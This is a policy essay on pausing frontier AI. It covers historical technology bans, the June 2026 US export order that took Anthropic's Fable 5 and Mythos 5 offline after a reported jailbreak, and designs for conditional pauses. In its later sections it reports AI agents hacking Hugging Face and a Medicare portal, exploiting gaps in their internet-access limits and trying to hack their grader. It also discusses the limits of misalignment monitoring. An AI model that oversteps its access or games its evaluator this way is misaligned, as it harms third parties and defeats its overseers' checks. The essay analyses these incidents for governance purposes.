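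Exit conditions explain some of what these five do not. The stops that ended soonest had conditions that officials or scientists could meet themselves, by writing a policy, completing a review or improving a laboratory. Ending the supersonic ban required a technical advance that took decades, and the laser treaty has no exit condition. The embryo clause is an exception, because Congress could let it lapse in any year but has always renewed it.

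These comparisons can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not which one is right. An explanation with only a 50 percent chance of matching each case would still match at least eight of the eleven about 11 percent of the time. With five independent explanations like this, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one would do that well. The pattern in exit conditions is especially suspect because it was first noticed in the same table used to test it.

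The cases are also not independent, since both gain-of-function pauses used powers that NIH had developed for recombinant DNA. Many of the entries are judgements made with hindsight. Facebook looks very strong because it was rich, though its partners abandoned it within months. Someone writing the table in 1996 could not have known whether the laser treaty would hold.

### Whether money and rivalry make AI different

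Many people think none of this applies to AI, because so much money is involved and governments see it as a contest for power. Mustafa Suleyman thinks technologies spread by default, and he expects growing nationalism, freely shared models and large rewards to spread AI too. Even the Ottoman Empire, which did without its own printing press until 1727, only delayed the adoption of printing. Suleyman therefore proposes more safety research but not a slowdown. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, has similarly argued that military and economic competition selects for useful technologies over the long run.

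The cases in the table give these arguments some support. Most of the losing sides were weak, and Facebook, the strongest, gave up only a side project, whereas the companies building frontier AI would be giving up their main business. Human Rights Watch conceded a related point when comparing blinding lasers with fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without human control. Blinding lasers would not have transformed war, but autonomous weapons might, so countries could feel forced to match their rivals. The group reasonably concluded that this made a ban more urgent, but it also makes a ban harder to get. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the same treaty system in 2013 and had not agreed on a ban by the end of 2025.

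Harrison replies that a technology that may be unstoppable over centuries can still be delayed for a year or a decade, which could be long enough to matter. Harrison also points out that states have given up even nuclear weapons. Sweden could build them by the late 1950s and formally abandoned its programme in 1968. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal and gave it up by 1995. Protesters there had earlier forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989.

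The nuclear examples are weaker than they first appear. Sweden's leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and thought it too expensive. Kazakhstan received American money and technical help to disarm. Neither country gave up something it expected to decide its future. Harrison's estimates of the protests' influence are also modest, at 1 to 15 percentage points in Sweden and 5 to 15 in Kazakhstan. Still, both cases show that rivalry leaves governments some choice about which weapons to pursue.

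Supersonic flight is a closer test of whether a ban can survive international rivalry, because the United States banned it over land while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were developing supersonic airliners. The ban survived because it also applied to foreign aircraft, so American companies did not lose their home market to rivals. But American airlines could still use supersonic jets over the oceans, and a country that stopped training AI models would have no comparable exception.

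Rivalry can help a ban if each side fears the other's weapon more than it values its own. A Chinese laser weapon on sale in 1995 convinced governments that such weapons would spread quickly. An agreement on AI would be easier to reach if governments thought any lead would be brief and the danger shared, and harder if they expected the first country to build advanced AI to stay ahead.

Money gives AI companies more power to resist a stop. Harrison concedes that the geoengineering experiments that protesters halted were university projects, which are easier to pressure than large companies. But training the most capable models is so expensive that only a few companies can do it. A government trying to prevent embryo editing has to worry about every competent fertility clinic in the world, while one trying to pause frontier AI would, at least at first, have far fewer developers to watch.

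## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had just released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and by that night nobody could use either. Anthropic was the only developer the government had to deal with. The department lifted the ban eighteen days later. It never published its evidence, so the public record consists mostly of Anthropic's statements, remarks by officials (many of them anonymous) and leaked letters.

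### An executive order that avoided licensing

By the spring of 2026 the most capable AI models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, and the White House wanted to examine such models before release. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) recount in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House withdrew it after technology leaders had already arrived for the ceremony. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump's change of mind reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the industry. Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the version Trump signed on June 2 cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days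 to 30.

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two would choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release described in news reports.

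Officials have since cited the order as proof that the government does not license AI models, but its wording is narrower. Nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, while another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days after the order.

### Three days on the market

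Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many harmless ones. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic had warned at launch that no model was likely to be immune to jailbreaks.

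The company had told the government several times about the release date, and officials had not objected, a source close to Anthropic told Axios. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
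- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.
- At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe.
- At about 5:30 p.m. a letter imposing export controls arrived. Anthropic puts the time at 5:21.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

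The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, began "Until further notice" (News Times, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's report). Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

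### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce regulates exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It normally adds items to its control list through a public rule. With an "is informed" letter, it can instead tell one company privately that a certain kind of export now needs a licence, effective immediately.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to keep computer chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order restricted access by almost everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident.

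The provisions that Lutnick cited fit the order badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of them covers military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter identified no such use and applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. Lutnick also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed that law's consultation and public notice procedure. They also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the ban (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

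It is also doubtful that a person who uses a model remotely receives an export. The user gets answers, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Commerce explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it a stretch to call an exchange with Fable a release.

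The government's likely reply is that access to a model might eventually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

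*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis written three days after the letter, is somewhat more favourable to the government. Rozenshtein argues that the weights are plainly technology, so Commerce could restrict Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them. Some of a model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build a hacking tool that the rules already control. But that would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

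On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Its American business depended on Fable, and its programmers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the export control statute and that the models' output was information the government may not restrict in this way. Anthropic obeyed the order and did not join the suit.

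Legion's lawsuit was difficult. Judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of the law, but Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge an agency. A challenger must instead argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably removed the main reason for a judge to rule, and no decision appears to have followed. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore not know whether the letter is lawful.

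### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and that the model then found some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also acknowledges that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

Sacks gave the administration's version the next day. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the barrier between the consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos. Rozenshtein quotes him as calling the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government imposed the export control "reluctantly". A source familiar with the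 government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. On this account, Anthropic could have avoided the ban by pausing access while it investigated.

Anthropic responded on the night of the ban with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities few, minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It also said the government had provided only verbal evidence. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that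 the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

Anthropic's account is more specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it. The government has published nothing that contradicts it. But Anthropic chose the tests, wanted its product back on sale, and had itself given Moussouris the report. The dispute over the alleged refusal is harder to settle. Officials described hours of talks, while the Anthropic source described a 90-minute deadline with no explanation of the threat. Both accounts could be true if the officials were alarmed by details they did not pass on. The officials also had little time to learn whether a narrow flaw was a sign of a wider one, although testers inside and outside government had failed to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing.

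Part of the disagreement is about what should count as dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. A government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which is the standard Anthropic's defence depends on. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second approach, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late.

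On the evidence Anthropic presented, the government did not follow either approach consistently. If any model with these abilities was too dangerous, GPT-5.5 should have gone offline as well. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That would be a good reason to single out Fable if the jailbreak had exposed abilities specific to Mythos, which Anthropic denies.

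With no evidence published, people suggested other motives for the order. According to one report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer cautions that the report rested on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. Others saw the order as retaliation. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two sides were in litigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused them, and Amazon's warning is enough to explain the timing.

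### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick relaxed the ban in stages. In a letter of June 26, he allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had evaluated "diversion risks" and decided that suitable safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained banned.

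The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not publish a finding on what had been wrong or why the model was now acceptable.

Anthropic's post from that day gives the fullest account of the terms. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is odd, since the supposed failure of the old safeguards had justified the ban, but Anthropic is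 the only source for it.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. The company had not been legally required to do any of this before June 12. It presented the commitments as an extension of existing cooperation, but it made them while its main product was off the market.

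Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many different attacks it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June finding would score low on the first criterion. A scale written by developers will reflect their view that only new abilities matter, but there was no agreed scale in June.

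### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

In the last week of June, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival and the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that complying was the best way to reach a wide release quickly.

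The limited preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the ban on Mythos. OpenAI said it had acted at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes officials approving customers case by case under unclear criteria. OpenAI sent a list and received feedback, but its executives said they could not explain how the White House was making its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

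CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called this a green light from the administration, and a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally right, since OpenAI had received no order. But OpenAI had just seen its competitor lose two products in an evening. A person familiar with the Anthropic letter had called it "a de-facto licensing regime" because other companies would not want to cross the White House. As with Libra, officials could hold back a product without an order that anyone could appeal. OpenAI complained that such reviews were unsustainable, but it complied.

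### The framework nobody published

The June 2 order had required the voluntary framework by August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through it in Washington with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Secrecy was harder to defend after July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models.

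Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those last two terms. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. Companies were encouraged to submit models close to their finished form, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

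The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. The reason may be a wish to encourage open models, or the practical difficulty of recalling a file that thousands of people have copied. That difficulty is a reason to review open models more carefully than closed ones before release, since the developer of an open model could not repair every copy the way Anthropic could repair Fable.

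In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy about such an important technology is inconsistent with democratic values. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies know rules that their competitors do not. The tests may need to stay classified because detailed results could help attackers, but that does not explain the secrecy about the procedure or about which officials can delay a release.

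CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. As of early December, neither the government nor any developer appears to have publicly described a model going through it. Companies may be using it in confidence, so the lack of reports is not evidence that it has lapsed, but outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever changed or delayed a release.

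### A fast stop without a stated standard

The government used three methods in as many months:

| | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | Export licence requirement | None | None, since taking part is voluntary |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Evidentiary threshold | Not published | Not published | Classified tests |
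| Exit condition | None in the letter | None published | End of the review period |
| Length | 18 days | About two weeks | Up to 30 days |

The letter was the only one with legal force. Fable went offline about a day after Amazon's call, far faster than a funding agency or a court could have acted. The government could move at once because the legal authority it used already existed, and that authority was broad enough for the government to threaten criminal penalties. It may not lawfully cover the case, but that matters less if the company complies and the government settles before a judge rules.

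The order worked because the models' weights had never left servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so Anthropic could end everyone's access. A similar order would have little effect on an open-weight model, and none on a foreign company that ignored American law.

A small group was enough to bring about the order. Amazon and the other companies that called supplied the warning, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic acted on it. A group of cybersecurity experts urged the government to reverse the decision because defenders were losing a tool they used to find flaws before attackers did. The ban also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Despite the ban, Anthropic wanted the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

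Lutnick did not have to meet any published standard of evidence. Once he had sent the letter, the burden of proof was on Anthropic, which did not know exactly what would satisfy him. Sacks wanted the ban lifted once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, while another official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that it had to last until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within weeks. The final terms were closer to Sacks's version, with the four commitments added. Anthropic could meet them by its own efforts, which probably explains why the ban was so short.

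No one is known to have suffered harm from Fable or Mythos before the ban, so the ban meets the definition of a preemptive stop, although hundreds of millions of people could already use Fable. OpenAI's delay came earlier in a product's life, but it followed a request rather than an order. Whether the ban prevented anything depends on what Amazon's report showed, and the public has not seen it. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have got the same results from GPT-5.5, which stayed available throughout, so the ban denied them almost nothing. If the report revealed a wider weakness, the ban gave Anthropic eighteen days to fix it while nobody could exploit it. Now that the new classifier blocks the method, the government could let independent experts examine the report with little risk.

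## What a conditional pause on frontier AI would need

The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 without publishing a standard for imposing the ban or naming a condition for lifting it. Under a conditional pause, developers would know in advance what would stop their work and what would let it resume. No government has adopted one for AI, but in the autumn of 2026 the leading companies proposed versions and tried small ones on themselves, which gives some evidence of how each part might work.

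### What would stop

A developer builds a frontier model in stages, and a pause could begin at any of them. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. During reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for correct answers and successful actions. Staff then test the model, start using it in their own work and eventually release it.

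Pausing release is the simplest option and the closest to drug approval. It keeps a dangerous model from the public, but the company can still use the model to help build its successor, and thieves might copy it. It also would not prevent accidents during testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one such accident, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which helped convince Anthropic's chief executive that development should slow down. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents at the time, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack.

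Companies tried four kinds of pause in 2026:

| What stops | What carries on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Smaller experiments and work on existing models | Anthropic's delay from November to January |
| Training and evaluation of the strongest models | Work on other models | OpenAI's pause in September |
| Using a new model to help build the next one | Other uses of the new model | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
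| General release | Training and internal use | Anthropic's hold on new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |

The 14-day wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, faster and faster. It is a small trial of a rule Amodei wants made law. The legal version would last 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters).

A company can pause without a statute or proof of danger, but it can also resume whenever it likes, and outsiders may not know that it has stopped. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose its September pause until the end of November. A government's pause also binds rivals, which removes much of the commercial reason to resume early. Companies can't easily do the same by agreement. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts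 agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

### What would start it

Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that would block any training run above a set number of calculations. Officials could apply the limit before a model existed, and the count would leave little room for dispute. But a fixed limit is hard to keep relevant. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to identify models that need extra scrutiny. A data centre performing 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second, a size that some regulatory proposals mention, would reach that total in just over a day. The computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year, and better methods let developers achieve more with the same amount.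 Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit whenever a model matches the previous best with less computing power.

Tests of a model's abilities measure danger more directly than its computing power does, but they find only the dangers that someone thought to test for. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 uses both measures. In Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a model's computing power determines whether it must be tested, and the test results determine whether the government may block it. The tests cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

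An incident is the easiest trigger to explain. OpenAI's September pause followed several, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on TechCrunch. In one, an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which leaked users' images. But with this trigger, officials act only after something has gone wrong, and only if they hear about it. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and Information Age reported that the Australian government did not find out until September. A rule that halts a company's work after an incident also gives the company a reason to describe incidents as minor.

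OpenAI proposed a fourth trigger in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. A model gives a probability to each possible next word fragment. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

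*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss on private code that the company kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematical problems, so a seemingly small drop accompanied a very large gain in ability. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

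Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to adopt common limits on this and other measures, and not to cross each limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. This is effectively a conditional pause. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

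The measure is available before reinforcement learning and long before release. It also captures improvements in method that a count of calculations misses. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than computing power alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining why loss makes a poor limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the best models usually improve by less than that difference in a year. A company that reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining and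 make its model much more capable by other means, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic.

An outside body could fix the second problem, but not the first, by testing every model on the same secret text. Loss would work better as an early warning that a model needs thorough testing than as the limit itself. Anthropic's proposal uses computing power as a similar early warning. A serious incident could start a pause whatever the tests had found.

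### Who would have to show what

The best evidence on how well developers can currently show that their models are safe comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

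The same review would lead to opposite decisions depending on who had the burden of proof. If a regulator had to show that a significant risk probably existed, as the Supreme Court required in the benzene case, METR's best guess would rule out a pause. The review's phrase "far from adequate" would justify one if the developer instead had to show that its model was safe, as drug companies do. Neither result seems quite right for July 2026. A pause would have stopped models that the reviewers thought were probably safe, while a finding of low risk would have suggested that Anthropic's safeguards worked.

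A workable rule could shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer at a set trigger, when tests find that a model is capable of serious harm. The government would have to show danger before that point, and the developer would have to show safety after it. The developer could no longer use what is now the main argument for safety, that the model is too weak to do serious harm. It would have to rely on its safeguards or its alignment training, where METR found the evidence thin. A pause designed this way might therefore begin at the first trigger and last some time, unless companies improve that evidence beforehand.

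Reviewers also need to see what the company sees. Amodei compares embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November, but it can ask them to delay publication. That would be tolerable for research but a serious weakness in a review that decides whether OpenAI may continue.

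### Who could order it

The EU comes closest to having the necessary power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have publicly restricted or withdrawn a model.

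Under the Act, the Commission may demand safety measures after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU. Oddly, the Article requires only that withdrawal, the stronger step, be necessary and appropriate. EU judges would probably add the conditions they set in the Pfizer case, including a scientific assessment that goes beyond conjecture. A larger gap is that the power covers only models on the European market. The Commission could not use it to halt training in California, and a company could respond by not selling its newest model in Europe.

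American state laws give regulators information but no power to stop anything. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had it rewritten to resemble California's law. Another authority could still use the reports as evidence for ordering a pause.

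At the federal level, the nearest thing to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The one-page pact, which Trump called "morally binding", has "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed and told reporters the accord was "a start".

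Anthropic had asked for much more in June. Amodei wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. A government agency or private testers under government supervision could run the tests. Fines would be tied to a company's global revenue, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework came out on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department used a different power to take Anthropic's models offline.

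By November the company wanted to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- evaluators must work inside the companies;
- a speed limit must prevent AI from improving itself without human control;
- the industry as a whole must pace its progress.

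Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and uses "pacing" to mean slower progress that leaves time for safety work. Pacing and pausing differ less than this suggests, since a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days is a short halt on one use of a model. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the federal law.

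Britain has decided not to legislate alone. Its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on December 6 that the country could lose access to the newest models if it passed a law, and that no country could pass such a law by itself. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that officials also fear losing the early access to American models that the UK's AI Security Institute relies on for its tests. That fear is reasonable, because the June ban did cut the institute off. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

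Byrne is right about the law, and the American ban on supersonic flight is a precedent for applying national rules to foreign products. Reynolds is probably right about the bargaining position. An airline that wanted to serve New York had to obey the FAA, whereas an AI company might decide that British customers were not worth an extra review. Leaving the EU would cost a company more because its market is larger. The United States would have the least to fear from a threat to leave, since the leading developers outside China are American companies.

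### Who would support it

The United States and China moved closer on AI in the autumn, though not towards a pause. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Axios reported that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, a technology columnist, wrote in December that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

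None of this commits either country to stop anything. The reporting channel may still matter, because a pause triggered by incidents works only if both governments learn of them. A shared record of AI accidents might also convince both governments that the danger is real, much as the sale of a Chinese laser weapon helped the case for the 1995 treaty.

The companies have gone further than the governments. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. Altman and Brockman said the September pause that followed came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes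 Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

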